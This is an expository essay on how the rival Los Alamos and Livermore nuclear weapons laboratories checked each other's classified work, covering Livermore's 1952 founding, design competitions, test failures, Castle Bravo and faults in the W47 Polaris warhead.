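# Rival Nuclear Weapons Laboratories as Error Correction in Classified Research

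## What do the weapons laboratories do, and what can go wrong in their work?

Two laboratories in the United States can each design a nuclear weapon, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. They compete and criticise each other's work. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts of a weapon. In open science, researchers often learn of a mistake when an outsider reads their paper and repeats the experiment. Most of the three laboratories' warhead work is secret, so very few outsiders can check it. Since the country stopped nuclear testing in 1992, weapons designers also cannot settle a disagreement by detonating the device. They therefore depend largely on the other laboratory to find their mistakes.

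### The three laboratories

Los Alamos opened in 1943 as the design laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Livermore followed in 1952. Each warhead type in the US stockpile has one of the two as its parent laboratory, which is responsible for the nuclear part of the design and for judging whether it still works. The replacement for a warhead can come from the other laboratory. Los Alamos designed the W78 missile warhead, but its replacement, the W87-1, is a Livermore design. Los Alamos also makes plutonium components as well as designing them.

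Sandia began as a division of Los Alamos and became a separate organisation in 1949. Its engineers design the radar, the neutron generator, the systems that arm and fire the weapon, and the controls against unauthorised use. They also fit the finished warhead to its missile or aircraft. Sandia Lab News (2025), the laboratory's own newspaper, calls this role "lead systems integrator" and notes that Sandia has no design authority over the nuclear part. Sandia can test most of what it makes in ordinary above-ground facilities, but Los Alamos and Livermore cannot test their work this way, so the problem of checking without a test falls mainly on them.

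The warhead assignments in the table come from the Department of Defense's *NNSA Nuclear Security Enterprise*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters. The operators come from the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), and the staff numbers come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024).

| Laboratory | Nuclear design responsibility | Partners in the operating company | Weapons staff, 2022 |
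|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | W76, W78 and W88 warheads; B61 bombs | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University | about 11,300 |
| Livermore | W80 and W87 warheads; B83 bomb | Bechtel, University of California, BWX Technologies, Amentum | about 7,700 |
| Sandia | None; non-nuclear parts of every type | Honeywell | about 14,100 |

The government owns all three sites through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, and pays contractors to run them. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the Army's engineers used contracts to attract scientists the government needed, according to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*. Congress wrote it into law in 1946. NNSA has around 2,000 federal employees overseeing about 59,000 contractor employees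 at eight sites, according to the July 2026 count in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). With so few staff of its own, NNSA probably could not recheck much of the laboratories' technical work. The Department of Defense is in effect the customer, since it states what a warhead must do and operates the missiles and aircraft.

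The rival laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have the same owner and the same customer, and the University of California is a partner in both operating companies. Battelle, a partner at Los Alamos, is also a subcontractor to Livermore's operator, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026) mentions an affiliation with Texas A&M, another Los Alamos partner. These ties need not soften technical criticism, because designers at the two sites still work for different directors and use different methods. But when officials call either laboratory "independent", the word refers to its technical judgement, not its ownership or funding.

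### The nuclear explosive package

The nuclear explosive package, which some official documents call the physics package, is the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes two stages inside a case. The primary is a plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by high explosive. The secondary may contain uranium, lithium and other materials. When the high explosive detonates, it compresses the pit and a nuclear chain reaction begins. The energy from the primary then sets off the secondary.

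All of this has to work on the first attempt, perhaps decades after the factory assembled the warhead. The obvious way to check is to explode one, and the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Without such tests, the laboratories run experiments on parts of the problem. In one kind, which GAO describes in its audit, scientists shock a substitute for plutonium until the metal flows like a liquid. In another, they compress real plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Large lasers reproduce, on a small scale, the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding weapon. None of these experiments tests a whole package, so designers need a computer model to predict how one will behave. They compare the model with the new experiments and with the records of the old tests.

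*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) is the fullest public account of how the laboratories check themselves. Congress ordered it from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The report's committee wrote that theory and models of very complex physical processes are incomplete, and that scientists need experiments to validate them. Even when designers could test, the results were "sometimes strikingly different" from the best predictions available.

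The old tests are of limited help. The National Academies explain that a test generally involved the nuclear package and not the entire warhead, and that many tests were experiments on new concepts. Designers then used the models to estimate performance in conditions that no underground test had covered. A model can also match every recorded test only because two of its errors cancel. The errors may stop cancelling once a material ages or a factory replaces a part, and the old test records will not show this.

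### Kinds of error

According to the National Academies, review protects against overlooking a technical option, relying on poor data or methods, and "simply making an embarrassing mistake". Dividing the possible errors a little more finely is useful because different people are in a position to notice different kinds.

A team can start from a wrong physical assumption. During the Cold War, Livermore researchers developed and began to test a concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible. Such an error is hard for the team itself to see, because colleagues who have worked together for years tend to make the same assumptions. The National Academies cite the risk of "groupthink or blind spots" as one reason for having a second design laboratory.

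Coding and arithmetic mistakes are more ordinary, and they can happen even when everyone understands the physics. A programmer might enter a density in the wrong units or drop a minus sign from one equation among thousands. The program may still run and produce a believable figure for the size of the explosion, so even a very good physicist who looks only at the result could miss the mistake.

Manufacturing faults can also make a warhead differ from its design. If a machinist cuts a component slightly too thin, or a plant switches to an adhesive with a different composition, calculations based on the drawings will be wrong for the warhead on the missile. This risk deserves more attention now than it did ten years ago because the W87-1 will be the first warhead in more than thirty years with newly manufactured pits. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress in April 2026 that the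 agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on weapons production (Williams, 2026).

A sound warhead can become defective as it ages. Its plutonium slowly changes through radioactive decay, and its explosives and plastics change chemically. For example, a seal might harden and leak in a type of warhead whose seals nobody had thought to inspect. Researchers are still studying how plutonium ages, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists this work among the agency's current programmes.

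Lastly, a laboratory can overstate a claim to its sponsor. A director might assure the Department of Defense that a new design will meet its requirements when the calculations show only that it probably will. The error is in what the sponsor is told, and the scientists themselves may have made no mistake and may know the limits of their results. Of these errors, only this one can benefit the laboratory, at least for a while, since an assured sponsor is more likely to fund the next stage.

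### Why outsiders cannot do most of the checking

US law puts most of this work in a category called Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whose definition is reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of the nuclear materials that go into them. Information stays in the category unless the government declassifies or removes it, so secrecy is the default. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this default to the Manhattan Project, where all atomic-energy information was "born classified" and hardly anyone thought about principles for releasing it until the war was nearly over. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the government can now release information only if it finds that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

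A physicist at Livermore who finds a flaw in the standard treatment of some part of a warhead cannot send it to a journal, because the work is classified. A university group could not replicate the work either, since it would need plutonium, specialised facilities, classified computer programs and the records of past tests. Outsiders can dispute the government's policy or the physics in the unclassified literature, but they cannot examine the calculation behind an official statement that a given warhead will work.

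The laboratories get some outside review despite the secrecy. Sandia has long had close ties with the commercial electronics industry, which the National Academies regard as a kind of informal peer review of its ideas. The government also gives security clearances to outside scientists. JASON, a group of scientists that advises it on defence questions, has reviewed the laboratories' work many times. Such reviewers bring a fresh perspective and have no warhead of their own to defend. But the National Academies point out that they may come from other disciplines and might not be able to do the work they are judging.

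The National Academies' own study illustrates what cleared outsiders can and cannot do. Every committee member held a clearance, and the committee visited all three laboratories and discussed classified details. It sent its questions in advance, then relied on each laboratory to choose suitable speakers and topics. It is hard to see how else the committee could have run such a study, but a critic who needs the laboratory's help to find the evidence is in a weaker position than a stranger who can read a published paper and is motivated to find fault with it.

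### Three meanings of rivalry

If the critic has to be able to design a warhead and also be cleared to see one, the obvious candidate is the other design laboratory. The relationship between Los Alamos and Livermore, often called a rivalry, involves three different activities, which do not catch the same errors.

In a design competition, two teams answer the same military requirement with different designs, and the government chooses one. The laboratories held more than 50 formal competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies say that design competition "is not a type of peer review". Competition widens the range of ideas and makes it less likely that everybody overlooks a good option, but it does not by itself check the winning design, because the losing team has spent its time on its own design. This mattered less while nuclear testing continued, because a test explosion in Nevada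 would show whether the winning design worked.

Peer review is criticism of technical work by people who did not do it but could have. The reviewers look for weaknesses in the original team's documents and calculations. A group of reviewers told to hunt for serious flaws is called a red team. Peer review costs relatively little and can examine the work in depth. But because reviewers start from the original team's account of the problem, they can check every step and still miss a question that team never asked.

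Independent assessment requires more work from the second team. The team starts from the weapon itself, gathers evidence from inspections, experiments and old tests, runs its own models, and judges for itself whether the weapon is safe and reliable. No one compares the two laboratories' answers until this work is finished. If the answers differ, at least one laboratory needs to explain its result. A misplaced minus sign in a Los Alamos program, for example, is unlikely to turn up in a program that Livermore wrote separately. If the answers agree, that provides some reassurance, but both laboratories may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same old tests.

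Someone has to take warheads apart to find a badly machined part or a leaking seal, because models based on the drawings won't reveal either. A rival team becomes useful afterwards, when people disagree about how serious the defect is. A competitor's clearest advantage over a friendly reviewer is perhaps in catching overstated claims. It has the knowledge to recognise the exaggeration and, if the two laboratories compete for the same money, a motive to point it out. The same motive could also lead it to exaggerate the fault.

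A second secret laboratory provides only one critic, though one with full access and comparable skill. An open field has many potential critics, most of whom work for different employers, and occasionally one of them knows something no one would have thought to ask about. How far a second laboratory can replace that open community also matters outside nuclear weapons. If a government gathered its most advanced AI work into one closed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive work, the researchers would lose many of their outside critics, and the project would have to find some critics internally.

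## Why was a second laboratory founded in 1952?

Livermore's founders wanted a second laboratory because they thought Los Alamos was taking too long to build a hydrogen bomb. Their arguments in 1951 and 1952 were mostly about speed, staff and military needs, and they said little about checking Los Alamos's calculations. Livermore became a real rival only after it opened, partly because of an unwritten rule that its sponsors intended as protection for Los Alamos.

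### The hydrogen bomb dispute

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, much sooner than Western experts had expected. Like the American bombs of the time, it was a fission weapon, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, also fuses light atoms and can be far more powerful. Edward Teller, the physicist who had been the main advocate of a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos during the war, thought the United States should respond by building one. So did Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley.

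Supporters of the bomb believed that the Soviet Union would eventually get one. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* reports their argument that if the United States held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that then owned the weapons programme, was much less keen. So was its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, regarded the bomb as mere gadget-making and described Lawrence and his allies as "drooling at the prospect". President Truman overruled the doubters on 31 January 1950 and ordered the work to proceed.

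Los Alamos did not oppose the hydrogen bomb, and after the Soviet test its managers proposed to speed up weapons work. In March 1950 the staff began a six-day week that lasted almost three years. In a 1954 press statement, reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983), the director, Norris Bradbury, said that thermonuclear research had never stopped after the war, but that a hydrogen bomb depended on advances in fission weapons, so those had to come first. There were other obstacles, and *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter from a history of the programme, names computing and tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, as the two obvious technical ones.

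The work began to produce results in 1951. In March, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the design idea that made a practical hydrogen bomb possible. In May, a Los Alamos test called George showed that a fission explosion could ignite thermonuclear fuel. Its yield was 225 kilotons, equal to the energy of 225,000 tons of TNT. By October, even Oppenheimer's committee was recommending a full test of a thermonuclear device. Los Alamos carried out that test, called Mike, in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Bradbury could therefore claim in 1954 that his laboratory had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon in existence. He was hardly neutral, since he was answering a book that he thought questioned his staff's loyalty, but the test results support his claim.

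### Teller's campaign

Teller, who had moved to the University of Chicago, did not think any of this was enough. In December 1951 he asked the General Advisory Committee to back a second laboratory, but it refused. Oppenheimer's summary of the meeting did not mention the discussion, according to the *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the period.

The Air Force was more receptive, for reasons that Ramos (2020), a Livermore physicist, explains in *The Second Weapons Lab*. It wanted bombs of about one megaton (1,000 kilotons), so that one aircraft could do the work of a fleet. The Army, shaken by massed Chinese attacks in Korea, wanted small weapons for the battlefield, and the Navy wanted some for its carriers. Los Alamos had to serve all three. Oppenheimer then took part in a study which concluded that small weapons, not hydrogen bombs, were crucial to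 defending Europe. Air Force leaders took this as an attack on their strategy. They cut off his access to their secret documents and tried to set up a second laboratory near Chicago with the University of Illinois.

In the usual story, Teller briefed the Secretary of Defense in March 1952 and a new laboratory followed within months. Ramos credits David Griggs, a geophysicist and the Air Force's chief scientist, with getting Teller, a professor in Chicago, into the Secretary's office. Griggs invited Teller to join the Air Force's science board and introduced him to its chairman, General Jimmy Doolittle. Griggs and Doolittle then arranged the briefing. Ramos also suspects that Griggs was getting information about the hydrogen bomb from Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, but says he knows of no records showing this.

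Teller next briefed a subcommittee of the National Security Council that included Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal at the AEC. A senior defence official told Dean that he wanted a second laboratory, and the Secretary of State agreed. William Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, was also pressing Dean that spring. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Foster accepted that the existing programme had met Truman's order, but he wanted it enlarged at once because organising people and facilities would take a long time. His memorandum does not ask for a second laboratory by name. He argued from precaution rather than from evidence of Soviet progress, writing that the government could "only assume" the Russians might be as far along as the Americans. In November 1951, Air Force analysts had found no sign of a thermonuclear weapon in debris or other evidence from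 the latest Soviet tests.

### Lawrence's offer

Political pressure explains why the AEC gave way, but not why the laboratory ended up in a small California town. The best account of the location is *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), in which the laboratory's own historian used archives to trace two of Lawrence's earlier projects.

The first was a giant particle accelerator, which Lawrence proposed after the Soviet test as a way of making tritium and plutonium. It was too big for Berkeley, so in 1950 the AEC put the prototype on a disused naval air station at Livermore, about forty miles away. The machine never ran reliably. Prospectors then found large uranium deposits on the Colorado Plateau, which removed much of the reason for building it, and the AEC gave up on the programme in August 1952. But the project left the AEC with a large site and a connection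 to Lawrence, one of the most admired managers in American science.

Lawrence's other project was an experiment for the George test. Early in 1950 Herbert York, one of his former students, heard that Los Alamos was short of people for its hydrogen bomb work. York and a colleague, Hugh Bradner, agreed to measure the temperature of the thermonuclear reaction from the X-rays it gave off. They prepared much of the equipment at Livermore. The explosion destroyed the detectors in a fraction of a second, but the data had already travelled through buried cables to a recording station. The group broke up afterwards, but officials remembered how well it had done.

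In December 1951 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who disliked the advisory committee's negative attitude, asked Lawrence about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence sent York around the country to find out what Teller and other supporters wanted, and in February 1952 Lawrence showed Teller the site. Teller wanted something grander but did not object. The AEC now had a fairly cheap proposal, with buildings and a few experienced people ready to start. Oppenheimer and Dean, the two leading opponents, both testified in 1954 that this had helped change their minds, and Dean recalled "a whole raft of young imaginative fellows".

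On 27 May 1952 the commissioners decided to ask the University of California for instruments and component tests for the thermonuclear programme. The university agreed a month later. Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 employees, about 50 of them still in Berkeley, and a first-year budget of $600,000. York, who was about 30, ran the laboratory. He took the X-ray room of the old naval infirmary as his office because its lead walls stopped anyone outside from overhearing secret conversations.

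### The arguments on each side

Supporters of a second laboratory had three main arguments, which they sometimes conflated: competition would make Los Alamos work harder, new people would try ideas that the older staff had passed over, and the armed forces were asking for more kinds of weapon than one laboratory could easily develop. Only the third argument depended on a shortage of capacity, which the government could have fixed by enlarging Los Alamos.

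Opponents worried mainly that a second laboratory might compete with Los Alamos for scientists and scarce materials just as Los Alamos was preparing its most important test. Few physicists knew how to design a nuclear weapon, and Los Alamos was already borrowing staff from Berkeley. Dean took this concern seriously, and after agreeing to the new laboratory he insisted that it not compete with Los Alamos for people or materials. The new laboratory also risked hurting morale at Los Alamos. Bradbury complained early on about Livermore's activities, and Washington Monthly describes Los Alamos scientists as feeling undermined from the start.

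Lawrence's offer weakened the objection about divided talent because he planned to use his own young physicists. But some of them might otherwise have kept helping Los Alamos, as they had with the George test. The opponents were right that Los Alamos did not need a second laboratory to build the first hydrogen bomb. The case for fresh ideas was harder to judge in 1952 because nobody knew what the new laboratory would design.

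### Was Livermore meant to correct errors?

In the traditional story, Teller and the Air Force fight for the hydrogen bomb against Oppenheimer and a complacent AEC. In Washington Monthly's version, Teller wins over Congress with Lawrence's help and gets a laboratory to pursue the bomb at full speed. Hacker calls this kind of account "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete" but not exactly wrong. His own account includes Teller's campaign and adds Lawrence's accelerator, York's experiment and the empty naval station. It is better supported because it draws on letters and contracts from the time, although both he and Ramos worked for Livermore and might be inclined to give its Berkeley founders more credit.

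Neither version gives reviewing Los Alamos's designs as a reason for founding Livermore. The National Academies came closer to giving that reason in 2015, when they called the second laboratory a "risk-reduction step" that made groupthink and blind spots less likely. They said the decision to found it came partly from an understanding that people do better work when equally skilled peers challenge them. They also mentioned the complaint by Teller and others that Los Alamos was neglecting the hydrogen bomb.

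The reference to competition fits the record, because Teller wanted a laboratory that would compete with Los Alamos. The reference to groupthink looks more like a later interpretation. The National Academies' committee wrote sixty-three years later, for a Congress that had asked about peer review, and its historical chapter cites no 1952 document in which an official gives this reason. When the AEC approached the university, it asked for instruments and component tests to support Los Alamos, and Foster's memorandum is about getting more weapons sooner.

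In a looser sense, the founders did want to correct a mistake. Teller thought Los Alamos had misjudged what was worth working on, and a second team can help when the first overlooks a good technical option. But he wanted the neglected work done elsewhere, and did not propose that one laboratory check the other's calculations. Such checking was less necessary while both laboratories could still test their designs.

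### York's "new ideas" policy

Livermore opened without a precise mission. In his first formal plan, York expected a staff of only 81, who would mainly run diagnostic experiments for Los Alamos while contributing to "longer range development of new ideas". Teller thought this made the new laboratory a charade to keep the Pentagon happy, and he threatened to leave unless it could design thermonuclear weapons itself. According to Ramos, Lawrence talked him out of leaving, and Dean, who did not want to antagonise Teller's admirers in the Pentagon, allowed Livermore a part in the thermonuclear programme. Even so, on 8 September 1952, six days after the opening, Dean wrote that the AEC could not possibly draw up a specific charter for the laboratory. No one had settled whether it would be permanent or conduct its own tests.

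Livermore had an unwritten obligation not to compete with Los Alamos for staff or materials and not to duplicate its designs. The ban on duplication probably did more than any formal charter to make Livermore a rival. Livermore could not copy Los Alamos, and its leaders did not want to remain assistants to the older laboratory, so they had to find designs that Los Alamos was not pursuing. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis on the two laboratories, lists this rule among the main influences on their strategies, along with military demand, support in Congress for competition, and Livermore's position as the "second lab". The National Academies say that Livermore "was chartered" to pursue deliberately different designs. Given Dean's remark, it seems more accurate to say that York chose this policy and that the ban on duplication pushed him towards it.

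York and his colleagues called Livermore a "new ideas" laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fifty-year history lists the four parts of York's research plan: diagnostics for weapons tests at both laboratories, thermonuclear weapons, controlled fusion for energy, and basic physics. In weapons he favoured what he later called working on extremes. This seems to have suited him, as York (2004) recalled in *Interview with Herbert Frank York, January 16, 2004* that since boyhood he had "just glommed on to the superlatives". Los Alamos was busy with large hydrogen bombs for the Air Force, so Livermore looked for small, light weapons instead.

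The new staff also wrote their own computer programs. The mathematician John von Neumann had convinced Lawrence, York and Teller that nobody could design a thermonuclear weapon without a computer, and ordering one was among the laboratory's first acts. Ramos's *Legacies* (2020) describes how Michael May, who had just finished his doctorate and had never written a program, got the job of modelling the flow of energy through a thermonuclear device about a week after he arrived. He took a textbook by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar from his shelf and worked from basic principles.

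Separate computer programs later helped the laboratories catch each other's coding mistakes, but Livermore built on existing ideas about the hydrogen bomb. Its designers knew the Teller–Ulam idea, and York was already sketching a modification of it at the second meeting of his steering group, before Los Alamos had tested the original. Von Neumann visited often, as did John Wheeler, a physicist who had led an earlier hydrogen bomb project, and the young staff took as many ideas from Wheeler as they could. If such a mentor held a mistaken belief about the physics, using different computer programs might not reveal it.

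### The first tests

Livermore's first three designs failed. The dates and yields below come from a list compiled by Tri-Valley CAREs, a local campaign group.

| Test | Date | Place | Type of device | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 31 March 1953 | Nevada | Fission | about 0.2 kilotons | Failure |
| Ray | 11 April 1953 | Nevada | Fission | about 0.2 kilotons | Failure |
| Koon | 7 April 1954 | Bikini Atoll | Thermonuclear | about 110 kilotons | Failure |
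| Tesla | 1 March 1955 | Nevada | Fission | about 7 kilotons | Success |

Ruth was a test of a new kind of fission device that the designers hoped would lead to smaller and more efficient bombs. They put it on a 300-foot steel tower, and more than half of the tower was still standing after the explosion. Wally Decker, a young engineer who watched through dark glasses, remembered only a small speck of light on the horizon. The team used a 100-foot tower for Ray, supposedly so that nothing would be left of it this time. Koon, the team's first thermonuclear attempt, yielded roughly a tenth of the megaton its designers expected.

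The National Academies are generous in treating these failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. The designers were beginners, and Los Alamos had already passed over some of their ideas, perhaps for good reason. A laboratory that deliberately avoids proven designs will fail more often, but so will an inexperienced one, and three tests are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

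After Koon failed, two of Livermore's young group leaders, Harold Brown and John Foster, told their colleagues that they were abandoning the line of research that Teller had set. Teller pressed each of them to try another device of the same kind, and both refused. Ramos's *Harold Brown and the Linda* (2020) describes how Brown reviewed the results of the 1954 Pacific tests and concluded that Los Alamos already knew how to build large hydrogen bombs, so repeating Koon would be pointless. He worked with York on a much smaller device instead. Livermore changed course because of test results and because junior colleagues were willing to contradict a famous founder. Los Alamos helped mainly by setting a standard that Livermore had not met.

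Foster's new fission device worked in the Tesla test of March 1955. Brown's small thermonuclear device, the Linda, followed the same month, and its yield was almost exactly what his group had predicted. The group set it off with a Los Alamos primary because Livermore did not yet have a reliable one. Ramos regards the Linda as the start of the modern American hydrogen bomb, but concedes that many people would disagree. *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published by the laboratory in *Science & Technology Review*, dates Livermore's thermonuclear breakthrough to the Pacific tests of 1956.

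Ramos also writes that if the Linda had failed, there would not have been another chance. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's growth. Its staff reached 300 by the end of 1952 and 1,000 by the end of its first year of operation. By 1954, before its first successful test, its annual budget had doubled to $14 million. In September of that year, five months after Koon failed, Lawrence formally made York the director. Perhaps a fourth failure would have ended this support, but Livermore seems to have lost very little of it after the first three.

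Livermore's sponsors had reasons to be patient. The Air Force and Teller's other allies in Washington had fought for a second laboratory and would not have wanted to close it after two years, and Congress liked competition. Lawrence's reputation helped, as did his belief that bright young people would get somewhere if left alone with reasonable support. The Army still wanted nuclear shells small enough for its guns, and Los Alamos was busy with the big bombs. Failed tests also produced measurements that the designers could use, although Decker observed that people who learn from failures do not always get to stay and show their best work. Livermore was first assigned a warhead to develop in 1955, for the Navy's Regulus II missile, but it remained a fairly minor supplier until the Navy chose it for the Polaris submarine missile in 1957.

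## What did the rivalry achieve while weapons could be tested?

The Polaris assignment made Livermore a competitor that Los Alamos had to take seriously. Over the next three decades the two laboratories designed much smaller, lighter and safer warheads. They seem to have found few errors in each other's work, mainly because exploding a weapon and measuring the result was a better way to find them.

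### How a design competition worked

A competition started from the Department of Defense's ranked list of requirements for the new warhead, known as its military characteristics. According to Miller, Brown and Alonso's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987), nuclear safety came first, followed by size and weight, then protection against scattering plutonium in an accident. Reliability came fourth, ahead of yield, economical use of nuclear materials and simplicity of operation. When two requirements conflicted, the designers had to favour the higher-ranked one. In 1982 the department added durability and ease of rebuilding, but only as unranked goals.

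Each laboratory then developed its own design with a team from Sandia. Los Alamos worked with Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, and Livermore worked with a Sandia branch that opened nearby in 1956. According to the National Academies, the branch's engineers took pride in making their non-nuclear systems different from Albuquerque's, although they still relied on Albuquerque for parts such as the radar. Each team engineered a prototype, had it built and tested it, learning more about the design at each stage. The government then chose one design, and the factories put it into production.

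The two laboratories held more than 50 formal competitions in four decades. The National Academies credit these competitions with large reductions in the size and weight of hydrogen bombs, which allowed the military to put the weapons on long-range missiles and then on submarines. In the contest for the W88, a late Cold War submarine warhead, both laboratories made notable reductions in size, so the government learned something from the losing design as well.

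Competition also improved safety. The National Academies' main example is insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. The ordinary explosive in several American weapons had detonated in accidents and scattered plutonium. Miller and his co-authors, all managers at Livermore, wrote that the new explosive would not have gone off in those accidents. By 1987, however, only a third of US weapon types had it.

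It is hard to say how much of this progress needed a second laboratory. The Manhattan Project pursued two bomb designs in parallel, and the National Academies say design competition continued inside Los Alamos until Livermore opened. They do not compare the later results with what a single, larger laboratory might have achieved.

### Why the laboratories followed different strategies

Los Alamos and Livermore had almost identical missions but approached weapons design differently. In *Warhead politics*, her 1995 political science thesis at MIT, Sybil Francis attributes the difference to the incentives the laboratories faced, including the unwritten rule against duplication. She had access to Livermore, which also issued the thesis as a laboratory report.

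That rule pushed Livermore towards new designs, and the other incentives made this strategy workable. The armed services wanted different weapons, so a laboratory with an unusual design could often find a customer. Congress liked competition, so the loser of one contest would probably still have a budget for the next. As the newcomer, Livermore also had to keep showing why the country needed it.

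The Polaris warhead illustrates these incentives. At a naval conference in 1956, Teller announced that Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine missile within five years. It would have to be less than a tenth of the size of any existing weapon of that power. His audience was shocked, but Livermore's rival, Los Alamos, concedes in its own magazine that his audacity "proved justified". The first version, which entered service in 1960, yielded about 600 kilotons, and a later version yielded more than a megaton.

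Teller's promise won Livermore an important customer. Francis's account describes no similar reward for a laboratory that found a mistake in its rival's warhead.

### The test as final judge

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests, 815 of them underground. Miller and colleagues called tests "the final arbiters" of designers' judgements, and the National Academies call test results the "definitive feedback". If a Livermore physicist doubted a Los Alamos calculation, Los Alamos could test the device instead of arguing for months. Reviews between the laboratories were therefore less frequent and less formal than they are today. They mostly followed failed tests, when all three laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw. Before a test, most of the checking happened within each laboratory, where senior designers reviewed their younger colleagues' predictions.

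These predictions were usually good the first time a new device was tested, because the designers had left generous margins. Problems tended to appear later, when they trimmed the device to fit a missile or tested it in extreme conditions. The W80, a Los Alamos warhead for cruise missiles, was ready for deployment when the laboratory tested one at the lowest temperature at which it was required to work. The primary produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to set off the secondary. Earlier nuclear tests had succeeded, and experiments without a nuclear explosion, including some in the cold, had not revealed the problem. Los Alamos changed the design, and a second cold test succeeded.

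Livermore probably would not have caught this by reviewing the design. Its managers wrote in 1987 that they still could not reproduce the failure on a computer from basic physics. The table gives other examples from their account.

| Warhead | Designer | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| W45, for several small Army and Navy weapons | Livermore | Half the expected yield after ageing | Nuclear test |
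| W52, for an Army missile | Los Alamos | Explosive too easy to set off by accident | Two explosions at Los Alamos in 1959, which killed six people |
| W68, for the Poseidon submarine missile | Livermore | Explosive decomposing and damaging the detonators | Routine inspection |
| W84, for a ground-launched cruise missile | Livermore | Lower yield than expected | Nuclear test of a unit deployed for a year |
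| B61 bomb | Los Alamos | Weaker performance in the cold | Nuclear test, after the W80's failure |

Miller and colleagues counted fifteen designs deployed since 1958 that had needed further nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. These included nine of Los Alamos's 25 designs and six of Livermore's 16, nearly the same rate. In about three-quarters of the cases, the problem was discovered only through nuclear testing. The managers do not credit Los Alamos with discovering any of the faults in Livermore's six warheads. They were arguing for more tests and had no particular reason to praise a rival, so they may have left something out. But their account fits the National Academies' description of a system in which the other laboratory usually got involved after something had gone wrong.

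### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos made the most damaging wrong prediction of the period. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, which is still the largest American nuclear explosion. Fallout reached people on the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. The authorities took three days to evacuate them, and many suffered radiation sickness. Fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom, Aikichi Kuboyama, died six months later.

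The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The more common one, lithium-7, took part in reactions that the designers had not expected. They had wrongly assumed that it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

Nobody at either laboratory seems to have foreseen this. The usual accounts of the test include no dissent at Los Alamos and no warning from Livermore, which was then eighteen months old. Livermore was in a poor position to warn Los Alamos, since its own first thermonuclear device failed five weeks later because of an unrelated mistake.

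A second laboratory could have repeated the Bravo calculation correctly and still got the wrong yield if it had made the same assumption about lithium-7. Livermore's physicists, who shared advisers with Los Alamos, might well have made that assumption. To predict the real yield, someone would have had to question it and measure how lithium-7 behaves under the conditions inside the bomb. Los Alamos discovered the error by testing the bomb, and the islanders and fishermen suffered much of the harm.

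### The Polaris warhead

The W47, Livermore's warhead for Polaris, went to sea during the 1958–1961 pause in nuclear testing. Miller and colleagues describe three faults that appeared after it entered service.

The worst defect was in a safety mechanism in Livermore's W47 warhead. Livermore wanted a warhead that could not produce any nuclear yield if an accident set off its explosive at a single point, but it had not achieved this for the W47 when testing stopped, and it could not develop a new design without tests. The engineers therefore added a mechanical safety device, which had to operate fully when the weapon was armed. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were confident in this one. But parts of it corroded, and it failed to finish its movement in many of the stored warheads that inspectors sampled. A large fraction of the warheads on the Polaris submarines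 would have been duds, and the number was growing. After testing resumed, Livermore replaced the primary with one that did not need the device and confirmed the new design in a nuclear test.

Maintenance crews also found corrosion in the nuclear material itself. Livermore tested a warhead with simulated corrosion to find out how much it could tolerate, and the Navy withdrew warheads with more corrosion than that. A test of how nuclear explosions affect equipment revealed the remaining fault, which was that a Soviet missile defence might disable the warhead. Livermore modified the design and tested it again.

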